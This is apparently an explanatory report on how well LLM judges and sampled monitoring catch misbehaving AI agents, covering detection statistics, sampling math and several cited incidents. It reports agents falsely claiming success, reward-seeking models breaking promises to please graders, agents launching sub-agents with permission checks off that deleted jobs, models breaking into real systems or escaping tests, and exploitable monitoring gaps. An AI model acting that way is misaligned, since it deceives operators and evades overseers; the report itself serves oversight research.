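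Tarre doesn't give the number of reports, which also matters. If there were only ten, a monitor that caught 74% of such cases would still catch all ten about one time in 20. Tarre also doesn't describe any comparison with resource metrics or security telemetry, which might have picked up some of the same incidents.

Measuring recall requires runs that the operator already knows to be bad, for example because testers planted them. OpenAI has run tests in which an agent tries to sabotage code, and its latest monitor caught every attempt, though the company says these tests are easier than real use in several respects. It also says it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic. Five months without an alert at the highest level could therefore mean that no agent schemed, or that the monitor missed one that did.

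## How accurately judge models recognise bad runs

OpenAI can't measure what its monitor misses because nobody knows what really happened in every live session. Researchers can measure a judge model's misses on a benchmark, where software inspects the database after each run. Advani did this on two benchmarks, looking for false success, the failure in the refund example.

### Runs with known outcomes

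Most of the runs (9,876) come from tau2-bench, a newer version of the customer-service benchmark that Cao and colleagues used. Models from eight families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, acted as agents for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. A run succeeds if the database ends up as the task specifies. 1,730 runs failed this test. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agents' closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot". That gave 616 false successes and 753 honest failures, in which the agent admitted it could not finish. The other 361 were unclear. A human reader agreed with the search's labels on 91.5% of 200 sampled runs.

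The "false success" labels can include runs in which the agent reports its actions truthfully. Suppose an agent cancels a booking that the airline's policy does not allow it to cancel, then accurately reports the cancellation. The run could count as a false success because the database is wrong and the message is confident. A judge would need to know the policy to catch the error, since the agent's message matches its tool calls.

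The other 1,879 runs come from AppWorld, where coding agents handle email, payments, shopping and similar tasks. These agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so the labels don't depend on wording. All 1,879 failed the benchmark's tests, but the agents reported success in 1,425 (76%). Advani excluded runs with no report and agents that always report success, so this figure doesn't describe AppWorld as a whole.

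### Scores close to chance

Five judge models (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1) read about 300 of the tau2-bench runs. Each judged whether the agent had completed the task and gave a confidence level. Advani used five versions of the prompt, which contained the full run, the run without its closing message, the run without any of the agent's prose, the full run with a checklist, or the full run with an instruction to go through it turn by turn. Advani also gave three of the judges the benchmark's own specification, including the list of expected actions.

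Advani reports the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a set of scores ranks runs. If *S* is the judge's suspicion score, and someone picks one bad run and one good run at random, then

AUROC = P(*S* of the bad run > *S* of the good run) + ½ P(the two scores are equal).

A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A judge below 0.5 tends to rate good runs as more suspicious than bad ones. AUROC doesn't depend on where the operator sets the alarm or how common bad runs are, so it is useful for comparing judges. But an operator can't use it alone to predict how many alarms will be correct.

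Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge at telling false successes from true ones, scoring 0.64 when it read runs without the closing message. At that score, given 100 pairs of one false and one true success, it would rank about 64 correctly. It scored 0.58 on the full run and 0.63 with the task specification. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, peaked at 0.57 and 0.55. All of these scores are poor, and the gaps of a few hundredths between them could be chance because there were only about 100 runs of each kind.

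The AppWorld result looks worse, but it is weaker evidence of how well judges recognise bad runs. Three judges saw 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, each as a bare list of API calls, and the best AUROC was 0.54. The judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task. The correct answer was "no" for all 200 runs, so a judge that answered correctly with equal confidence every time would have scored 0.5. An operator could also separate the two groups by reading the status that the agent wrote. Telling false successes from true ones is harder and more useful, but the test didn't include any true successes.

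### What sways a judge

On tau2-bench, three judges scored runs with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted failure, whether or not the agent had succeeded. On AppWorld, where there was no closing message, Advani concludes that the judges took long and complex sequences of calls as a sign of success, even when the agent had read data but changed nothing.

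To test the effect of wording, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures as confident reports of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. The new wording alone changed the verdicts of two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on only 11 of 45 runs each. Removing the closing message raised Sonnet's AUROC by just 0.06, so confident endings probably aren't the whole explanation.

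Judge models can also struggle because the transcript may not show whether the run succeeded. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that some tasks in the original τ-bench require no change to the database. A polite hand-off to a human can therefore be the right ending for one task and a failure on another. In the paper's test, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model labelled 99% of runs as failures and had an AUROC of 0.43, where 0.5 is chance.

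*BabelJudge* (2026), which asks judges to choose the better of two traces, describes two further weaknesses. A judge may overlook a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or a call to the right tool with the wrong values. For the airline, the second could be a refund call with someone else's booking number.

### Simple classifiers did better

Advani also trained much simpler classifiers on the labelled runs. They count words and two-word phrases, give more weight to rarer ones, and learn which combinations are associated with false success. On AppWorld, they count API calls instead of words. The table gives the AUROC of one classifier, which combines many small decision trees.

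| Runs used for testing | tau2-bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Models absent from training | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Tasks absent from training | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Airline after training on retail, or the reverse | 0.67 | – |

The AppWorld classifier separated the same two groups of failures that the judges saw, so its score of 0.95 is no more useful to an operator than their 0.54. The score of 0.83 on tau2-bench is better evidence. The labels and the classifier both rely on closing messages, which is a concern, but a version trained on everything except the closing message still reached 0.92 on randomly selected runs.

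Unlike the judges, the classifiers had the advantage of labelled runs from the same kind of work. They lost most of their lead over the best judge when they moved from airline to retail work. Adding 50 to 100 labelled runs of each kind from the new domain brought a simpler version back to between 0.79 and 0.83. An operator who can label that many runs must have some way to tell which are bad, though it may be too slow or expensive to use on every run.

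Advani reports that if staff can review 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes, with half of its flags wrong, while the best judge finds 13%. Advani doesn't name the data split behind these numbers, but we can infer it. Recall times the share of bad runs equals precision times the flag rate, since both give the share of runs that are bad and flagged. For the classifier, the share of bad runs is therefore 0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72, or about 7%, which matches the full mix of true and false successes on tau2-bench. Its results at flag rates of 5%, 10% and 20% imply an AUROC of roughly 0.91 or more. That fits the random split, where the classifier had trained on other runs of the same tasks, better than the split with new tasks, where its AUROC was 0.83. An operator with new tasks should therefore expect to find fewer than 72% of false successes.

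The same calculation for the judge gives about 45% bad runs, so its 13% comes from the smaller, more balanced set. Flagging 10% of that set can catch at most about 22% of its bad runs. This makes the comparison unfair to the judge, but correcting it changes little. If 7% of runs were bad, the judge's error rates suggest that it would find about 15% of them and that roughly nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

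### Newer judges and better evidence

Advani's judges are old by late-2026 standards. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested other judges on 2,160 airline and retail runs from tau2-bench. The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict 98% of the time when it read a run twice, but it judged 92% of the runs that failed the database check to be successful.

Im and a colleague then labelled 120 runs by hand. In 11 of them, the agent had made a change it should not have made, such as cancelling a booking that didn't qualify. As a judge, GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11 of these runs, and the strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6. When Im gave GPT-5.6 Sol the airline's or retailer's policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the correct runs. The policy seems to have made it more likely to fail any run, whether or not the agent had made a mistake.

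A simple rule also caught all 11 runs by checking whether the agent had changed the database on a task that called for no change. It was bound to, because Im counted a run among the 11 only if it contained an unexpected change. For the rule to work, someone must also specify in advance which requests should lead to a change, which is harder in live service than on a benchmark.

The human labels also cast doubt on the benchmark. After weighting the sample to represent all the runs, Im estimates that people and the database check disagreed in about 18% of runs on whether the agent had handled the request correctly. Some apparent judge errors on tau2-bench are therefore probably errors in the check.

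Using a larger judge model doesn't seem to be enough to make scoring accurate. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges, up to GPT-5.4, on scoring planned tool calls for invented business tasks. On the hardest tasks, without a reference answer, the judges' agreement with a rule-based scorer was 77% to 82%, with little difference between small and large models. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in one judge changed its agreement by at most 0.3 percentage points.

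A small judge model can find faults that are visible in the trace. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built correct runs at a simulated refund desk, then copied them and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a skipped eligibility check or a refund of the wrong amount. The judge, Qwen2.5 14B, received the procedure, a list of fault types and an instruction to check each step. It flagged all 200 faults that left the agent's final message unchanged, and none of 100 correct runs.

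However, the same judge rarely checked the final message. One message falsely added that the agent had cancelled a linked subscription, which appeared nowhere in the trace. The judge reviewed every step, found no errors and passed the run. It always caught one of the four invented claims that Mohammadi used, but it caught the other three only once in 42 runs. When a real model handled the refunds, the judge flagged 6 of 13 faulty runs. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up an order and then replied as if it had resolved the problem, much like Advani's false successes.

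Mohammadi also shows how recall can mislead. A judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of faults that didn't affect the reply. It could not have detected these faults, because the text it read was identical to the text from the correct run. It flagged correct runs just as often. The right measure of its skill is its flag rate on the faulty copies minus its flag rate on the correct originals, which is zero.

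*RUIBench* (2026) tests agents that control robots. The agents often claimed success when the images they could see showed failure. A fresh judge that saw only the final images recognised 70% of these false claims by Claude Code and 81% of those by Codex. These rates are far better than Advani's results, probably because the images showed the outcome, but they don't measure how many true claims the judge would have rejected.

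Letting a judge look things up helps as well. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools to search the web and inspect the files, databases and documents that agents had worked on. The judges' average F1, which combines precision and recall, rose by 0.13 to 0.72. Looking up an outcome is easier than inferring it from a transcript, though a judge still has to look in the right place. Giving a judge more text doesn't always help. Ye and colleagues found that their judge did no better with server logs. They later extended their test to 14 models, and a judge with only the transcript missed 37 of 96 safety violations.

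### A judge that noticed but could not report

A judge can also detect a fault that the rest of the system then does not act on. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied software-generated test conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders in Singapore. In 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the automated quality gate flagged nothing.

The gate never used the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described problems with the shopping cart or order confirmation. The rubric covered only customer intent, brand voice and personalisation, so the judge recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice.

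Connecting the notes to the gate would have only partly fixed the problem. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations, but two people who independently reviewed 80 conversations found defects in 15 (19%) and 9 (11%) of them. If the sample was typical, most of the notes had no matching defect.

These findings support extending the airline's rubric questions about refunds to every claim in the closing message. It is still unclear how well that would work, because Advani's checklist covered broader questions, such as whether the agent had made all the required calls, and Mohammadi didn't test a separate check of the reply.

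### Right outcome, wrong procedure

The database check also misses some bad runs. An agent might refund the right amount without verifying the customer's identity, or make the correct booking but invent a baggage rule. Cao and colleagues call a run a corrupt success if the final state is correct but the agent broke at least one of six conditions on the way. Four of the conditions concern integrity. The agent's actions must follow the policy, its statements about the policy must be true, its claims about its own actions must match what it did, and the data it reports must match what the tools returned. The other two require the agent to respect the customer's stated wishes and answer direct questions.

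No run can be both a corrupt success and one of Advani's false successes, because the database is right in a corrupt success and wrong in a false success. Counting corrupt successes can make a model look much better than it is. On retail tasks, Mistral Large 3 completed 68% of runs and Kimi K2 Thinking completed 61%, but when Cao and colleagues excluded corrupt successes, Mistral fell to 16% and Kimi to 27%.

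Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt successes that their GPT-5 judge reported on airline tasks and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, depending on the agent. Some of the judge's errors were minor disputes over wording, such as "forfeited" versus "non-refundable". When GPT-5 was also the agent, the judge flagged 32 of about 120 successful runs, and about two of those flags were wrong. That is a false-positive rate of around 2% if all the runs it didn't flag were clean.

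This judge had the policy and the correct answer for each task, which a live judge usually doesn't have. Cao and colleagues didn't look for missed violations in the runs it passed, so its recall is unknown. Violations were also common in the runs it judged, which makes high precision much easier to reach than in traffic where they are rare.

### Correcting the flag rate

A judge with known error rates can give a good estimate of how many runs are bad, even if it is wrong about many individual runs. This estimation method comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models. The method uses the judge's sensitivity, or recall, and its specificity, the share of good runs that it passes.

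*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation. The flags consist of bad runs that the judge caught and good runs that it wrongly flagged:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the airline's judge flags 3% of runs, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. The true rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%. Out of 10,000 runs, about 128 are bad. The judge catches about 103 of them and wrongly flags about 197 good runs, for a total of 300 flags. The correction estimates how many runs are bad but doesn't identify which of the 300 flagged runs are bad.

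When bad runs are rare, the estimate of how many there are depends heavily on the judge's specificity. With a specificity of 0.99, the same 3% flag rate would mean that 2.5% of runs were bad, and with 0.97 it would mean that none were. Lowering sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60 only raises the estimate from 1.3% to 1.7%. Measuring specificity precisely takes many labelled runs. If the judge wrongly flagged 4 of 200 good runs, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.95 to 0.99, so the airline could not rule out a true rate of zero or of 2.5%.

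The correction also becomes unreliable if the judge is barely better than chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it is unstable when its denominator is small. Advani's figures for the best judge at a 10% flag rate imply a sensitivity of 0.13 and a specificity of about 0.92, which makes the denominator about 0.05 and multiplies any error in the observed rate by about 20. Zhang and colleagues describe an even worse case, a gate that flags nothing, for which the formula gives zero or a negative number however many bad runs there are.

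*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction on a GPT-5.4 judge that decides whether two comments on a scientific paper make the same point. It estimates a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97 from 164 labelled pairs, then applies both to 65,704 pairs. This assumes that the judge has the same error rates across all the pairs. An airline would make the same assumption if it estimated the rates on simple refunds and applied them to complicated rebookings, or kept using last year's rates after the judge had changed.

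### When the agent learns from the score

Error rates can also change because the agent changes. Suppose the airline trains its agent to get better scores from the judge. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including both issuing the refund and writing closing messages that the judge scores highly. The true rate of bad runs might stay at 1.3% while the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.40. Flags would then drop from 300 to about 249 per 10,000 runs. Correcting with the old error rates would give an estimated true rate of 0.6%, and the airline would wrongly conclude that bad runs had fallen by about half.

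None of this requires the agent to know about the judge, but some models learn to reason about whatever scores them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy was taught that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other was taught the reverse. Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

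The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so what the model had learned about its grader had a much larger effect in the late version.

Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor in live use as a grader, although they didn't test one. A model that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward behaves just like an honest model whenever the grader rewards honesty. Good scores therefore can't be used to distinguish the two, and they may behave differently only where the judge is weak or absent.

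Adjusting prompts by hand causes a milder version of the problem. If engineers try 50 sets of instructions and keep the one the judge scores highest, they select partly for better work and partly for the judge's mistakes. A second judge not used in tuning would help, but it may miss the same errors. In Verma and colleagues' test on hard tasks without a reference answer, a panel of all six judges did no better than the best single judge. The airline would have firmer evidence if it regularly compared a random sample of promised refunds with its payment records and kept the results out of both training and prompt tuning.

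## How much traffic to score

In the earlier example, scoring all 10,000 of the airline's daily runs costs $135. An operator with millions of runs, or with a judge ten times as expensive, may prefer to score a sample. The right sampling rate, meaning the share of runs that the judge scores, depends on which of the two purposes the scores serve. Estimating an average takes about the same number of scored runs however much traffic there is, but catching rare bad runs quickly requires scoring a large share of all runs.

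### Sample size for an average

Count each run as 1 if the judge passes it and 0 if it doesn't. If the true pass rate is *p*, a single score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *n* independent scores has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The standard error, roughly how far a sample's average tends to be from the true rate, is the square root of that:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With a pass rate of 90% and 400 scored runs, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. A fall from 92% one week to 90% the next could easily be due to chance.

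When the airline compares two periods with *n* scored runs in each, the variances add up:

SE of the difference = √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*).

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a change when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Suppose the airline also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of a given size *d*. An estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value 20% of the time, so *d* has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

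*n* = 2.80² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*².

For pass rates of 92% and 90%, this is 7.85 × (0.0736 + 0.09) / 0.0004, or about 3,200 scored runs in each period. The table assumes the airline scores 5% of its traffic, which is 500 runs a day.

| Change in the pass rate | Scored runs needed in each period | Days per period at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 98% to 96% | 1,100 | 2 |
| 92% to 90% | 3,200 | 6 |
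| 91% to 90% | 13,500 | 27 |
| 90% to 89.5% | 58,000 | 116 |

The airline has to score roughly four times as many runs to detect a change half as large. The first row covers false successes doubling from 2% to 4%. Detecting that change takes fewer runs than detecting the one in the second row, because scores vary less when nearly every run passes.

An operator with a million runs a day would also need to score 3,200 runs to tell 92% from 90%, which is about 0.3% of a day's traffic. An operator with 1,000 runs a day would have to score every run for more than three days.

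These numbers are for a perfect judge. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, like the one in the previous section, shrinks every difference to 78% of its true size. A two-point change in the true rate shows up as about 1.6 points, so the airline needs about 5,300 scored runs per period instead of 3,200. The formula also assumes that customers make the same mix of requests in both periods. If a storm grounds flights in the second week, the pass rate may fall because the requests got harder.

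### Waiting for a rare bad run

If the sample is random, the chance that it includes a given bad run and that the judge then recognises it is the sampling rate times recall. The expected number of bad runs up to and including the first detection is therefore

1 / (sampling rate × recall).

With 5% sampling and 80% recall, each bad run has a 4% chance of being detected, so the first detection takes 25 bad runs on average. If one bad run happens each day, that is an average wait of 25 days. The airline has an even chance of a detection within 17 days, but needs 74 days to be 95% sure of one. The chance of a whole month without a detection is 29%, so a month without one is weak evidence that the agent is behaving well.

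A better judge can't make up for a small sample. Raising recall from 80% to 100% shortens the average wait only from 25 days to 20, while doubling the sampling rate halves it. OpenAI's monitor may take 30 minutes to score a finished session, but that is trivial next to a delay of weeks. An operator who wants earlier warning of rare events should therefore usually consider scoring more traffic before scoring it faster.

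The formula gives the delay in bad runs, so the delay in days depends on how often they happen. If a fault in the refund tool causes 100 bad runs a day, the expected 25 happen in six hours, and a 5% sample is adequate. But at that sampling rate, an agent that copies the customer database only once has a 96% chance of going undetected.

### Strata and risk

An average over all traffic can hide a serious fault in a small part of it. Suppose 5% of the airline's runs are in Portuguese, and switching to a new model lowers their pass rate from 90% to 80%. The overall rate falls only to 89.5%. Detecting that half-point drop takes about 58,000 scored runs in each period, whereas detecting the ten-point drop among Portuguese runs alone takes about 200.

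Sampling by stratum means dividing the traffic into groups (strata) and choosing how many runs to score in each. A plain 5% sample would contain about 25 Portuguese runs a day, so the airline would need eight days to collect 200. If it scored 200 of the 500 Portuguese runs each day, it could compare one day with the next. To get the overall pass rate, it would multiply each stratum's pass rate by that stratum's share of traffic and add up the results. With 20 strata, however, the airline would make 20 comparisons each time, and at the 5% significance level about one of them would show a change by chance.

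The airline can also score a larger share of the runs where a failure would be costly. Suppose 1,000 of its 10,000 daily runs involve refunds, and it scores half of those and 5% of the rest. The judge flags 40 of the 500 refund runs and 9 of the 450 others. Dividing 49 flags by 950 runs gives 5.2%, which is far too high because refunds are overrepresented. To correct this, the airline weights each scored run by one divided by its sampling rate, so a refund run counts as 2 and any other run as 20. This gives an estimate of 40 × 2 + 9 × 20 = 260 flagged runs out of 10,000, or 2.6%. The standard error is about 59 runs, almost all of it from the nine flags outside refunds.

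Scoring some classes of runs more heavily catches rare bad runs sooner only if the airline has guessed right about where they happen. With one bad run a day and 80% recall, scoring 950 runs at random takes an average of 13 days to catch one. Concentrating on refunds cuts this to 2.5 days if the bad runs involve refunds, but raises it to 25 if they don't. If the airline never scores a class of runs, it will never catch the bad runs in that class, and no reweighting can recover the missing information. Every class should therefore have some chance of being scored.

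### Two-stage review

A cheap judge can read every run and send the suspicious ones to a better judge. Suppose 10 of the airline's 10,000 daily runs are bad. The cheap judge catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the good runs, so about 509 runs go to the second judge. That judge flags 80% of the bad runs it reads and 2% of the good ones, which leaves the airline with about 7 bad runs and 10 false alarms a day. If the better judge had read a random 5% of all runs instead, it would have read about as many and found 0.4 bad ones on average.

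The drawback is that a misbehaving run is caught only if both judges flag it. Overall recall is 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%, and it can't exceed the first judge's recall. Claude Code's two-stage check involves the same trade-off. An operator should therefore measure recall at the end of the pipeline. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that AI companies publish the share of staged attacks that reach human review, because later filters can discard what the first monitor flagged.

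Two-stage review also gives a misleading average if the second judge reads only flagged runs, because nobody learns what the first judge missed. Having the second judge also read a random sample of unflagged runs fixes this.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a better one

Prediction-powered inference turns that kind of sample into a proper estimate. The cheap judge scores all *N* runs, the strong judge scores a random *n* of them, and the average difference between the two judges on those *n* runs corrects the cheap judge's overall average:

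estimate = (cheap judge's mean over all *N* runs) + (mean of strong score − cheap score over the *n* sampled runs).

Suppose the cheap judge passes 90% of 10,000 runs, and the strong judge scores 500 of them. The strong judge fails 25 runs that the cheap judge passed and passes 5 that the cheap judge failed. Its pass rate on the sample is therefore lower by (25 − 5)/500, or 0.04, so the estimated pass rate for all 10,000 runs is 0.90 − 0.04 = 0.86.

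The combined estimate has a standard error of about 1.1 points, compared with about 1.6 points for the strong judge's 500 scores alone. The airline would need roughly 950 strong-judge scores to get the same precision without the cheap judge. The combined estimate is more precise because the two judges agree on 470 of the 500 runs, so the difference between their scores varies much less than the scores themselves. If they disagreed on 120 runs, the combined estimate would be less precise than the strong judge's scores alone, and the airline would do better to give the cheap judge's scores less weight or drop them.

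If the strong judge costs ten times as much as the $135-a-day judge, using it to score every run would cost $1,350 a day. Using it to score only 500 runs a day would cost $67.50, bringing the daily total for both judges to about $200.

Prediction-powered inference measures the cheap judge's errors on a random sample of current traffic, so unlike the earlier correction of the flag rate, it doesn't assume that those errors have stayed the same. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares the two methods and derives conditions under which prediction-powered inference is strictly more precise in large samples.

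However, that paper uses human labels for the correction. A strong judge is a cheaper substitute, but the estimate then moves toward the strong judge's scores, which may be wrong. If the airline's agent announces a refund that never happened and both judges score the claim as true, the average difference between them is zero and the correction does nothing. The method also corrects only the average, so it won't help the airline find a particular bad run.

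### How much of its own traffic Anthropic scores

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives some of the most detailed public figures on sampling. It describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models. The blogger thezvi reproduces a shortened version of the description in *Anthropic Risk Report*. One monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.6, reads only the model's output. A second, built on the newer Opus 4.8, also reads the prompt. Both review activity after the fact and cover most internal users.

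The last column of the table applies the formula for rare bad runs, with an assumed recall of 80%.

| Traffic | Monitor | Share scored | Expected bad runs up to the first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from the most common agent software | Opus 4.6 | All | 1.25 |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | 5% | 25 |
| Possibly impactful tool calls from the most common coding agents | Opus 4.8 | 25% | 5 |
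| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | 0.2% | 625 |
| All traffic | Opus 4.8 | 0.02%, not consistently | 6,250 |

At one bad run a day, 625 bad runs would take about 20 months and 6,250 would take about 17 years. Scoring 0.2% of outputs can still be useful for tracking an average, since it yields 2,000 scores per million outputs, but it provides almost no monitoring for rare misconduct.

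Some features of the system make the real delays shorter. The second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags, and roughly half of agent tokens reach the second monitor at some point, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic also samples individual outputs, and one run can contain hundreds, so misconduct that spans many outputs is much easier to catch than a single harmful command. If an agent misbehaves in 50 outputs and the monitor samples each one independently at 0.2%, the chance that it reads at least one of them is about 10%.

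The later stages of review also lengthen the delays. Flagged runs pass through further filters after the monitors, and researchers then read about 50 runs a week by hand, which happens to match the seven or so alerts a day at OpenAI. According to thezvi, the filters cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but lost most of the true positives in two of Anthropic's tests. If the filters lose half of the true positives, every number in the last column doubles.

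The formula also assumes that bad runs are as likely as any others to end up in the sample. Anthropic concedes that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. Its models didn't mention these weaknesses when staff asked them to guess the most important ones. thezvi objects to Anthropic excluding steps without a tool call on the theory that they can't be dangerous, and would rather give every output a small random chance of review. The exclusion would miss the airline agent's false refund message, which has no tool call.

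According to ai.rud.is, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March attacking the pipeline and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it isn't an independent check of the sampling rates.

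One incident at Anthropic shows the risk of scoring no traffic. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. ai.rud.is reports that people found out only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its most advanced models.

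### A search of 481 million transcripts

An operator who stores every trace can score more of them later. Anthropic did this after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic's monitoring of its own evaluations had been weak because it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the evaluations ended.

Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems, and disclosed them on July 30. The company had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to publish quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests in which Claude also had internet access. In August, staff gathering material for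 METR came across these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including logs of agents started by other agents, transcripts from training environments, and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage scanned all of them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude then read the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the first stage flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

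The four incidents involved seven runs. A random 5% sample would have had a 30% chance of including at least one of them, and a 0.2% sample would have had a 1.4% chance. For events this rare, a crude scan of every transcript is far better than a careful reading of a small sample. The scan worked because the misconduct required internet access, which leaves recognisable text in a transcript. A search for false refund claims could not rely on such text.

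The wide search still can't prove that nothing else happened, because no model read the 472 million transcripts that the first stage rejected. Even if a perfect judge read a random 100,000 of them and found nothing, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 100,000, or about 14,000 transcripts.

Searching old transcripts also gives very late warning. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest of the three incidents first disclosed happened in April and went undetected for about three months. The January incident took about seven months to detect. An operator that deleted its traces after 30 days could not have found either incident this way.

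### Eleven months without a flag

Anthropic also runs classifiers, smaller models meant to block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags. The flag count for these platforms would therefore have been zero whether or not contractors had asked for anything dangerous.

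Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in that period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic was probably lucky, and it could only check for misuse afterward because it had kept the transcripts.

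The retrospective count also shows how an operator could have spotted the fault. Even if the original classifiers, when working, would have flagged only one in a hundred of those 1,197 transcripts, they would have been expected to produce about 12 flags, and the chance of seeing none was less than one in 100,000. A total of zero was therefore strong evidence that the classifiers weren't working. To recognise this, an operator needs a rough idea of how many flags to expect from each class of traffic, but Anthropic's February risk report had not treated these platforms as a source of risk.

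The easiest protection for the airline is to record how many runs each class had, how many the judge scored, and how many it flagged. The airline can then distinguish a class with 9,000 runs and no scores from one with 450 scores and no flags. It can also plant runs it knows to be bad and send them through the same recording and sampling as real ones. With 5% sampling and 80% recall, 100 planted runs should produce about four flags, and the chance of getting none from a working monitor is under 2%. The airline would have to leave the planted runs out of its averages.

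## False-alarm budgets and alert rules

Whether anyone can act on a monitor's flags depends largely on how many are false. When misbehavior is rare, nearly all of them are false. Suppose a retailer's agent handles 100,000 runs a day, of which 10 are bad. A judge with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 9 of the bad runs and about 1,000 of the good ones, so its precision is 0.9%. At five minutes per flag, reading them all would take about 84 hours a day, or full-time work for ten or eleven people.

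### From review capacity to a false-positive rate

The retailer can avoid this by starting from the number of flags its staff can read. If one reviewer has time for 50 a day, and the judge still catches 9 bad runs, the false-alarm budget is 41 a day:

allowed false-positive rate = (flags the team can read − bad runs caught) / good runs = (50 − 9) / 99,990 = 0.04%.

The retailer's allowed false-alarm rate is about 24 times stricter than 1%. It barely depends on the number of bad runs, since it would be 0.05% even if there were none. The retailer can therefore set the budget before it knows how often its agent misbehaves.

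Meeting the budget is harder. Raising the judge's threshold usually lowers its recall, so the retailer has to measure recall again at the new threshold. Confirming a rate this low also takes many labelled runs. If the judge flags none of *n* good runs, its actual false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, so the retailer would need about 7,500 good runs with no false flags.

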